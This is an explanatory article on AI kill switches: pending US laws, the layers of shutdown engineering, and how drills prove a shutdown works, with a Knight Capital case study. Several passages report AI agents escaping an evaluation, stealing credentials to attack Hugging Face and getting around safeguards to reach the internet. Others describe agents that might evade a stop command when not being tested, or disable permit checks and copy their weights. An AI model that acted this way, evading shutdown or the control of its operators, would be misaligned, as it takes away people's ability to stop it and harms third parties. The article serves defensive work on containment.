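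The list does not mention training, which SB 1047 put first. The secretary could perhaps read "shut down" to include stopping training, but a developer could object that a model still in training is not yet in operation.

The sponsors present the act as a graduated scheme. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, and Lieu has written that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The text is looser, because the secretary must consider requiring measures such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version, but could leave them out of the rule. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which is not quite the same as using the mildest measure that works.

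The secretary could issue an order once a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The 300 agents fit this definition well, and unlike SB 53, the act would not require an injury. But the secretary would first have to learn of the attack, which the company would have 15 days to report. Unless the victim complained sooner, an order might arrive two weeks after the agents had finished. Until then, the company would decide for itself whether to use the controls.

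After a shutdown order, the act requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Read literally, that phrase does not apply to the shutdown itself, and the act sets no separate deadline for it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* takes the phrase to cover the shutdown too, and the sponsors probably meant it that way, but a company's lawyers would notice the gap.

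The duty to preserve weights and records would affect the design of the shutdown system. Wiping the machine a rogue agent is running on may be the quickest way to stop it, but doing so after an order could destroy evidence the company was legally required to keep. The system would need to save the records first, or store them continuously somewhere the agents can't reach.

Federal officials would use audits, operating records or inspections to check compliance after the company confirmed the shutdown. The act itself does not require a test beforehand, though the secretary's rule might. The act also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty form, but if a software bug made the company's stop command fail and its engineers fixed the bug in that time, the company could argue that it had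 never broken the law.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so a full shutdown would cost it more than the maximum fine for refusing. The secretary could also have the attorney general sue, and for the largest companies a court order would probably be a more serious threat than the fines.

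Oddly, the act might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which helped draw attention to it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast noted that OpenAI's agents began their attack during an internal evaluation, using a model that the company had not released. The government could answer that the act defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as something done in a controlled environment, and that agents on the open internet have left one. But the act doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers only technology that the company offers to third parties. If the 300 agents had escaped from a test of an unreleased model, the company would have had a good argument that the secretary could not order it to do anything.

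On 16 October, three federal agencies addressed this situation with ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". The agencies also told developers to expect agents to often find and exploit flaws in their controls. "Rapidly" is no more exact than "promptly", but the guidance applies at the stage where the Hugging Face attack began.

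### Senator Kennedy's bill

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and that the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

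In the Saturday case, the company would need a switch but could decide not to press it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* quotes Kennedy describing a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off". An emergency shut-off could mean pausing 300 agents or turning off the model for everyone. Kennedy conceded that the bill was imperfect but thought it necessary because the Senate would otherwise do nothing.

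| | What the company must be able to stop | How fast | Who decides | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives, within the developer's control | "Promptly" | The developer, under conditions it wrote itself | Statement of compliance and yearly independent audit |
| Risk containment protocol (proposed) | Computing, agents, internal access and deployment, each on its own | Depends on the standards the state adopts | The developer, or the state in an emergency | Demonstration and independent verification |
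| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | The running system and users' access to it | "As soon as practicable" after an order | The company, or the secretary of homeland security after a covered incident | Company's confirmation, then a federal check |
| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | An advanced model sold in the United States | No time limit in Kennedy's account | The company | None in Kennedy's account |

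### Objections to a mandated switch

Paul objected to the breadth of the idea. Anews reported that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and that he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as saying the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry from the Senate floor in one day.

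The other texts largely avoid the problem of breadth, because a program that only checks prescriptions would fall far below their computing thresholds. But a prescription service built on a frontier model would stop working when the developer shut the model down, even though the service's makers had done nothing wrong. SB 1047's infrastructure clause and the federal option of moving users to an earlier version are both attempts to address this. The second seems more useful because the doctor would still have a working service, provided the earlier version does not have the same fault.

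In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, expects companies to do only what the rule requires, "as opposed to competing on safety". Thierer also considers it very unlikely that officials could use such a law quickly enough to end a cyberattack. Given the 15-day reporting period, Thierer is probably right about the speed of a federal order. But this is not an argument against requiring the capability, because in the Saturday case the company's own engineer would use it. The concern about companies doing only the minimum is harder to dismiss, because a company that passes a test with 300 agents may not check whether its controls still work with 30,000.

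Lieu and Moran introduced the federal act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Reason also reported concerns that it was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so they had evidently been working on it already. Lieu argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He also cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring the capability, though this doesn't show that any particular version of it would work.

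Developers have also complained about being held to standards nobody has written. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told California lawmakers in 2024 that SB 1047 would "rely on standards that do not exist", Lacourt reported. The federal act could create the same problem. Its binding rule would be due 90 days after enactment, but its voluntary standards for shutting systems down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies could be under the duty for three months before the government told them how to meet it. California's plan would better address this objection if the state finished its standards before the duty began.

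Cost is another objection. Bhargava told TechTarget that these controls are expensive and difficult to build, and that existing systems do not necessarily have them. Some business customers already ask for them in their contracts, because they cannot unplug AI that runs on a vendor's computers. Developers may therefore have to build part of the system anyway. A legal duty would make the most difference for the rest, such as a way to stop a training run or the developer's own agents, because customers have little reason to pay for it.

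These texts all describe a result and let the company choose the engineering, which is sensible when the engineering changes every few months. But if the only time limit is "promptly", neither the company nor its verifier can know in advance whether six hours is too long. A fixed time limit for each level would settle that question without dictating how to build the controls.

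## How a shutdown system works, layer by layer

A frontier model runs as many copies on many machines, so turning off one machine doesn't stop it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are experimenting with layers of controls that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut off the computers the agents need. Some layers affect a single customer, and the crudest cuts the power to a building.

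The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each command in advance. They count from when somebody gives the command, which may be long after the trouble began.

| Layer | What the command does | Plausible time | What keeps going | What else it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User accounts and keys | Rejects one customer's new requests | Seconds to an hour | Other customers, and answers already in progress | That customer's products |
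| Request service | Stops passing requests to the model | About a minute | The model itself, and internal tools that reach it another way | Every product built on the model |
| Agents and their credentials | Pauses the agent programs and cancels their passwords | Seconds for programs, minutes to hours for passwords | Jobs already started on other computers | Half-finished work |
| Inference servers, the machines that run the model | Clears the model from the chips' memory | Minutes | The stored files | The company's own uses, perhaps including monitoring |
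| Training runs | Ends the job | Minutes | Copies saved earlier in the run | Work since the last saved copy |
| Stored weights | Prevents machines from loading the files | Seconds to minutes | Copies already running | Recovery from ordinary crashes |
| Cloud provider | Shuts off rented machines or their network | Minutes if arranged in advance, otherwise hours | Copies on other companies' machines | Anything else in the same account |
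| Electrical power | Cuts the supply to a building | Seconds from inside, hours or more through the grid | Other sites, and the same site if backup power starts | Other tenants, cooling and data in memory |

### Accounts and the request service

A customer's software sends a key, a long secret code, with each request. If the service checks the key against a central list every time, a canceled key stops working at the next request. Many systems save time by checking the key once and then issuing a temporary pass. A pass that lasts an hour can keep working for up to an hour after the company cancels the key. Shorter passes cut off access sooner but require more frequent checks.

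The request service receives all customers' requests and sends each one to a server with an available copy of the model. Removing a model from the service's list cuts off all customers at once. Anthropic appears to have done something like this on 12 June 2026, after a federal order barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, but the next attempt, 61 seconds later, returned an error message recommending another Anthropic model.

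Although the order covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order*. Presumably it could not reliably sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, and a company can cut off or spare only the groups it can identify.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available, which gave customers an alternative. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) described running sessions failing while new requests went to a different model without notice. Switching models this way keeps a product working, but a business that tested its software on one model may not realize that it is now using another. An error message is therefore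 probably safer, although more annoying.

The damage was limited because Fable 5 was three days old. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most businesses had not yet built it into anything important. The same command would break much more a year after a model's release.

Customers who got the error message could not tell what had happened to the model itself. A company can take a model off the list but leave it loaded on every server. Staff or internal agents with another route to it, such as the 300 in the Saturday case, can then keep using it.

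### Agents and the credentials they hold

An agent needs an answer from the model before each new step, so cutting off the model prevents the agent from starting anything new. But the commands it has already issued run on ordinary computers and can continue without the model. If the agent has begun copying a large folder, the copying continues until it finishes or somebody stops it. A program the agent scheduled to run every night will still run.

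To stop an agent properly, engineers pause the program that calls the model, end the jobs that program started, and cancel the agent's credentials (passwords, keys and passes). A developer can cancel only the credentials it issued. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private networks, code repositories and messaging service. OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help to cancel those. A good shutdown plan therefore includes other companies' emergency telephone numbers, which may save more time than a kill switch.

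The developer also has to find the credentials. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, notes that agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Searching for these accounts can take hours, while pausing the agents takes seconds, so it makes sense to pause them before searching.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause damage. An agent that was moving a customer's records may leave half of them in the old database and half in the new one. Developers can reduce this problem by having agents work in small steps, each of which either finishes completely or changes nothing.

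### Servers, training runs and stored weights

Inference servers keep the model's weights in the memory of their chips. Data centers normally run software that replaces any copy of a program that crashes. Before engineers stop the servers, they have to set this software to keep zero copies of the model running, or it will start the model again a few seconds later.

Reloading a model onto servers is fairly quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a server reading ten gigabytes a second can load in 100 seconds. Loading would take longer if thousands of servers read the same files at once, but a developer that deletes a model from its servers by mistake should lose hours of service at worst.

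Training runs save checkpoints regularly so that a chip failure doesn't force them to start over. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour, and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Stopping it at a random moment wastes an average of 15 minutes of work, or $25,000. Leaving the chips idle afterward costs $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day. A developer can therefore afford to stop a run on a suspicion if it can resolve the suspicion quickly.

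Long pauses also set a company back against its competitors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, and the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause at least shows that a leading developer can stop this kind of work when it decides to.

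Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to stop cleanly. The model practices tasks during such a run, sometimes as an agent using tools on a computer. Ending the training job stops the weights from changing, but engineers must also shut down the computers where the model was practicing.

A company can lock the stored weights by keeping the files encrypted and withdrawing the key that servers need to read them. No server can then load the model, but copies already in memory keep running, so this layer is mainly useful for preventing a stopped model from being restarted. During normal operation, it also prevents a server that crashes for an unrelated reason from reloading the model. Deleting the files would be more final, but it would destroy evidence and perhaps an asset worth billions of dollars. Neither measure affects copies outside the developer's systems.

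### Cloud providers and electrical power

The risk containment protocol in California's November report would involve cloud providers, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. A provider can shut off rented machines even when the developer's own controls have failed, but it usually knows only how many machines a customer is renting, not which model each one runs. Unless the developer has labeled the machines, the provider may have to suspend the whole account, including the monitoring software and the records that investigators will want.

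Someone at the provider also has to answer the phone. Colgan and colleagues list several ways this layer can fail, including an operator who is unreachable or unwilling. A court order could overcome a refusal, but not quickly. Cutting the network from outside the building involves even more people, because several companies' lines may carry data in and out, and one missed line is enough to keep a machine connected.

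At the electrical power layer, a power company can disconnect a data center from the grid, but the data center may keep running until its backup fuel runs out. Batteries take over almost instantly, and diesel generators usually start within a minute or so and can run for a day or more on stored fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

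Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power at short notice, and they call the grid a weak backstop at best. People inside the building can cut power more effectively because they can also switch off the backup supply, but this would shut down every other customer's machines in that part of the building and erase whatever was in memory. A shutdown plan can reasonably include cutting power, but only for cases where every more targeted control has failed and somebody knows which building to go to.

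### Keeping the switch separate

The most basic design rule is that a switch must not depend on the system it is supposed to stop. Facebook learned this on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the next day that a command during routine maintenance had accidentally disconnected the network between its data centers. A bug in an auditing tool that should have blocked the command let it through.

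Losing that network made Facebook's DNS servers unreachable. Computers use DNS to look up a site's address by its name. Facebook's engineers also used DNS to reach many of their internal tools, so the outage disabled the tools they needed to repair it. They could not connect to the data centers remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures meant to keep out intruders slowed them down.

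An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring its ordinary staff login for the stop command. If AI agents steal passwords, the security team may well freeze all logins, which would lock out the engineer who was about to stop the agents. The stop command should have its own login, its own network connection and instructions that people can read when the company's internal website is down.

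The rule also applies to AI monitors. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI overhauled its response system to include an AI guard that monitors other AI systems, with the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An AI monitor is a sensible way to start a shutdown quickly, but people need to be able to stop the agents without it. If the monitor and the agents run on the same model, a fault in that model could affect both.

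### Layers that fail together

Suppose that a company has three controls, any one of which could stop its agents, and that each fails once in every 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a broken login system. Each control still fails once in 100 uses, but a tenth of that, or 1 in 1,000, is the chance that the shared cause strikes. The other nine-tenths of failures remain independent, so the total is:

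1/1,000 + (9/1,000)^3 ≈ 1/1,000

The shared cause makes the system about a thousand times less reliable than the simple calculation suggests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and nuclear safety analysts have calculated such effects for decades.

A fourth control that used the same login would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve the risk, to about 1 in 2,000. A developer with money for only one improvement should therefore usually separate its existing controls.

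The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. A company's true figure is hard to measure because total failures are rare, and it is likely to be worse when an AI system is working against its operators. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could itself cause several failures at once, which would take a run of bad luck in an ordinary accident. A company can't multiply small probabilities together if the system is trying to make the failures coincide.

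### When the signal is lost

On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If two cars separate, the pipe opens, the pressure falls and the brakes come on by themselves. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe because a fault puts the system in a safe state.

An AI company can build something similar for its agents. Each agent program gets a permit to run for 60 seconds, and a separate computer renews it before it expires. To stop the agents, an engineer stops the renewals, and every agent pauses within a minute. This works even on machines the company has lost contact with, which an ordinary stop command would never reach. The software that checks permits must run outside the agent's program, where the agent cannot change it.

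The drawback is that a broken permit computer halts everything. In Facebook's outage, a fail-safe rule had the same effect on a large scale. The company had set up its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with its data centers, reasonably assuming that a server that lost contact had a bad connection. When the network between the data centers went down, all the DNS servers lost contact at once and withdrew, even though they were still working.

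The safe state also depends on the job. Pausing is usually right for an agent that writes software. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages might be better off keeping the service running for a few hours, then switching to an earlier version. The developer could give agents with internet access a one-minute permit and low-risk services a much longer one. It could also run several permit computers in different places so that a single fault would not stop either.

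### Who may use the switch

One contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* observed that governments' shutdown authority can be abused if it is too concentrated and is useless in an emergency if it is too diffuse. Companies have the same problem. An extortionist or angry employee could exploit a switch that cuts off hundreds of millions of users, but requiring six executives to approve its use would make it too slow for an emergency at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

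Companies can handle part of this by requiring more authority for actions that would do more damage if taken by mistake. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and an automatic monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, causing 100 false alarms a day. The company can tolerate these if each one pauses a single agent until somebody looks at it, but not if each one shuts down the public service. So a company can safely let software pause an agent, but cutting off every customer should require two people.

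Requiring two people to authorize a shutdown doesn't have to be slow if enough people qualify. Suppose each authorized person has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes. If the company names only two people and needs both, it will reach them in time 64% of the time. If any two out of five will do, that rises to more than 99%. This calculation assumes that each person's chance of answering is independent of the others', but five people who all live in San Francisco are likely to be asleep at the same time. Having some of them in London or Singapore is a simple way to reduce that risk.

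Restarting should require more approval than stopping, because an unnecessary pause usually costs money, while an unwise restart may let the agents resume working on somebody else's servers. The company should also record and review every use of the switch. It should not punish people for honest false alarms, because an engineer who expects to be fired for stopping a product launch will look for more evidence before acting.

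### Preserving evidence and restarting

Shutting a machine down erases its working memory, which may hold the best record of what an agent was doing. Engineers can preserve that memory by cutting the machine's network connection, pausing its programs and then copying the memory to storage. If 300 agents each use 16 gigabytes and the company can copy one gigabyte a second, the copying takes 80 minutes. Any attack on outsiders stops before the copying begins, because the agents are already disconnected.

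Logs need protection before the emergency starts, in storage that accepts new entries but does not let the agents alter or delete old ones.

Restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. Janardhan reported that power use at individual Facebook data centers fell by tens of megawatts during the outage, and that a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems. The company restored its services gradually. An AI developer has another reason to restart gradually, because it can watch a few agents for signs of the original problem before restarting the rest.

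Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July with new safeguards after a 19-day suspension (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Loading the models probably took very little of that time. A developer can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what it must establish before restarting, such as the cause of the fault and whether the fix works on a small group of agents. Executives should also be less reluctant to turn a model off if they know how they would restore it.

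### Where the time goes

The duration of an incident has four parts. Detection lasts until a person or a monitor identifies a problem. Decision lasts until someone with the authority gives a command. Action is the time the command takes to work, and confirmation is the time needed to check that it did.

The Fable 5 suspension shows that action can take up only a small part of the time needed for a shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes later, at 9:59 p.m., between two requests a minute apart. Anthropic disputed the need for the order and no agents were attacking anyone, so this is not a fair test of how fast it could act in an emergency.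 But unless engineers spent those hours preparing the shutdown, a faster switch would have saved at most a few minutes.

At OpenAI, detection took most of the response time. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the breach of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff found signs that their own models were responsible over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Suppose that detection took seven days (168 hours) and that decision, action and confirmation would each have taken an hour, for a total of 171 hours. A switch that worked in one minute would cut the total to about 170 hours, while detecting the attack within an hour would cut it to four.

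Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. Even a perfect switch would have been useless to a company that took a week to detect the attack, but with quick detection, a mediocre switch could have interrupted it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default, and that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Better monitoring of those tests would have helped more than any improvement to the controls.

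Responding to warnings was also a problem. OpenAI's August report said that an internal team had noticed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, that models under test were reaching the internet. The tests continued, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A rule written in advance could have ensured a response, for example by requiring OpenAI to pause any supposedly isolated test as soon as an agent in it reached the internet, and to keep it paused until someone had explained how.

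Confirmation is easy to neglect because a stop command usually produces a reassuring message. In the Saturday case, the message might show that 298 of the 300 agents have stopped. The other two may have crashed earlier or may still be working on machines that have lost contact with the control system. To find out, the company needs a list of its agents made before the emergency and evidence from outside the shutdown software, such as network traffic or server power use. If the software shows no agents running but a supposedly idle server is still sending out data, the shutdown is incomplete.

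## How to test that a shutdown would work

Until a company has used its shutdown system, it has only its engineers' word that the system works. In a September order, the Governor of California asked about a kill switch whose efficacy a verifier would confirm "on an ongoing basis". The order did not say what counts as confirmation. A verifier could read a shutdown plan once a quarter or stop real agents at 3 a.m., and the second would provide much better evidence.

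According to Wiblin, the November report calls for a tested plan and would also require companies to red-team it, looking for ways a shutdown might fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get into the shutdown controls.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What a good result proves | What remains unknown | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
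| Document review | The verifier reads the plan, the list of systems and the code for the controls | The plan has no obvious gaps | Whether any of it works | A few days of staff time |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an invented emergency without touching a machine | People know who decides and whom to call | Whether the commands work | Half a day for about a dozen people |
| Test on a copy | Engineers run the real commands on a separate, smaller set of machines | The commands work on that version | Whether the live system matches the copy | Chips and engineers' time |
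| Live partial shutdown | The company stops some of its real agents or servers | The commands work on real machines, and the company can restore them | Whether they would work on everything at once | Lost work and some risk to customers |
| Unannounced drill | The same, at a time the staff on duty do not know | Whoever is on duty can notice a problem, decide and act | Whether it would work against an AI system that resists | The same, plus the risk that staff overreact |

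The easiest tests are worth doing first. A document review could show that the stop command depends on the ordinary staff login. In the Saturday case, a tabletop exercise would probably have shown within minutes that the engineer had no authority to pause the agents and that getting permission would take until morning.

Red-teaming is best done on a copy of the system, because it would be too risky on the live one. Engineers can give an agent on isolated machines the goal of staying in operation, then see whether it disables the permit check, starts a duplicate of itself or tries to send out a decoy file labeled as model weights. Hired hackers can also try to trigger the stop command from outside. A test on 1,000 chips for eight hours costs $16,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

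A few people must know about an unannounced drill in advance so that they can call it off if a real emergency begins and stop a worried engineer from cutting off every customer in response to the staged alarm.

### How much a clean record proves

Companies will rarely need a full shutdown, so nearly all the evidence about whether it works will come from drills. The earlier calculation for an AI agent's rare failures also works for drills. If each drill fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate:

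p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. The paper gives it for more than 30 cases. The exact formula is safer for fewer.

| Drills without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Time needed at one drill a month |
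| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 100 | 3% | More than 8 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Almost 25 years |

A shutdown switch that passes thirty drills in a row could still fail nearly 10% of the time. At that rate, a company that needed its switch twice a year would expect it to fail about once every five years.

Stopping the 50,000-chip training run described earlier for a one-hour drill would waste about $125,000 in lost work and idle chips. Thirty drills would cost $3.75 million and 299 would cost about $37 million, not counting any delay to the company's next model.

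Automatic parts of the system are much easier to test. A company could have software pause an agent 3,000 times overnight on a copy of the system. If every pause worked, the company could estimate that control's failure rate at below about 0.1%. This would not test whether the engineer on duty answers the alarm. Only complete drills test the people along with the software, and no company can run thousands of them.

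One failure in 30 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%, so a company has a reason to relabel a failed drill as a rehearsal and leave it out. To prevent this, the verifier should register every drill before it starts and count it whatever the result.

Wiblin says the burden of proof would rest on the companies. If the law required them to prove, using only full drills, that their shutdown systems fail less than 1% of the time, a company that began monthly drills in January 2027 could not comply until late 2051. The state would do better to specify which drills a company must pass, how often and under what conditions.

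### Why drills overstate reliability

The formula is accurate only if drills resemble emergencies, but companies prefer to hold drills when little can go wrong. Suppose a shutdown works 99% of the time during office hours, when the experts are at their desks, and 80% of the time otherwise. Office hours make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If emergencies are equally likely at any hour, the shutdown will work about 85% of the time. A company that holds all its drills on Tuesday mornings will measure a failure rate of about 1%, but the real rate is about 15%.

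A drill held in calm conditions doesn't reveal failures caused by the emergency itself, such as logins freezing during an attack. An AI agent that can detect tests might also obey a stop command in a drill but evade it in an emergency. Drills should therefore include some bad conditions, such as a disabled login system or a manager who doesn't answer the phone.

Drill results also become less informative whenever the company changes its system. A company that updates its agent software every week will run 30 monthly drills on 30 different versions, but the formula treats them as the same system. If a major change makes the old drills irrelevant and the company has held only four drills since, the upper limit is 53%.

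Repeating the full program after every small update would be impractical. As with model evaluations, the company could run short automatic tests after each change and save live drills for major changes, such as a new model. It could also run a few unannounced drills each year, regardless of what had changed.

### A worked drill record

A hypothetical company runs 300 coding agents as 1,200 processes, or running programs, on 40 servers. At 3:10 a.m. on Saturday, 13 March 2027, its verifier has one agent start copying dummy files to an outside machine the verifier owns. Only two managers know about the drill.

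The engineer on duty reads the alert and orders all the agents to stop at 3:19. By 3:22, the shutdown software shows no agents running. But the verifier is also watching network traffic and sees one server still sending data. The company added that server in February, and nobody put it on the list. Engineers find and stop it at 3:53.

| Measure | Pass criterion | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
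| Time from alarm to command | 10 minutes or less | 9 minutes | Pass |
| Time from command to last process stopped | 5 minutes or less | 3 minutes on 39 servers, 34 minutes on the other | Fail |
| Share of processes confirmed stopped after 5 minutes | 100%, with evidence from outside the shutdown software | 1,170 of 1,200, or 97.5% | Fail |
| Services harmed | No interruption to customers or to internal services outside the drill | None interrupted | Pass |
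| Time to restore | 60 minutes or less from the decision to restart | 48 minutes | Pass |

The limits are illustrative, because no state has set any. The company should have to meet every criterion, so it fails the drill. If the verifier had averaged the stopping times across servers, it would have reported 3.8 minutes, well within the limit, even though 30 processes ran for more than half an hour after the order to stop.

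The record should also list the versions of the model and software, who knew about the drill, what went wrong and when the company fixed it. After the repair, the company repeats the drill, and both results stay in the record. The verifier should choose which agents to stop, because the company could otherwise pass the test on services by picking agents that nobody depends on.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

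On 1 August 2012, the New Jersey brokerage Knight Capital could not stop its automated trading software in time. The software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million. The loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

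The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, explained the cause in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old feature counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function elsewhere in the code and did not test whether the old feature would still stop sending orders.

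The function that should have stopped an old trading feature at Knight Capital broke in 2005, but the company had no reason to notice until the feature ran again. Seven years later, a technician installing an update missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. A signal meant for the new code activated the old feature on that server, and it kept sending orders because the stopping function was still broken. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

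The SEC found several things missing:

- Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Knight ended up with positions worth billions of dollars.
- The main monitoring tool relied on people watching it. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
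- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old feature on those servers too. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterward would have prevented that mistake. Knight had also received 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed the messages as alerts.

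Knight had built an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the software that failed.

Knight's experience also shows that tests can cause damage. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a check of test data to its recovery checklist but did not consider whether other systems might make similar errors. AI companies should have somebody confirm after each drill that every test setting is gone.

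### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule about this kind of risk. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that the agency was responding to the risks of fast automated trading. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must:

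- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits;
- reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates;
- let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems;
- send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades;
- keep direct and exclusive control of its financial safeguards;
- review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year and document the review;
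- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply and that the review took place.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, but it does not mention a kill switch or require a live drill. The SEC decided that Knight's controls did not meet this standard, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, listed controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally among the lessons for other brokers.

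Knight had held the required reviews, but its first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. A verifier who reads an AI company's shutdown plan could make the same mistake, which is a strong reason to require live tests as well.

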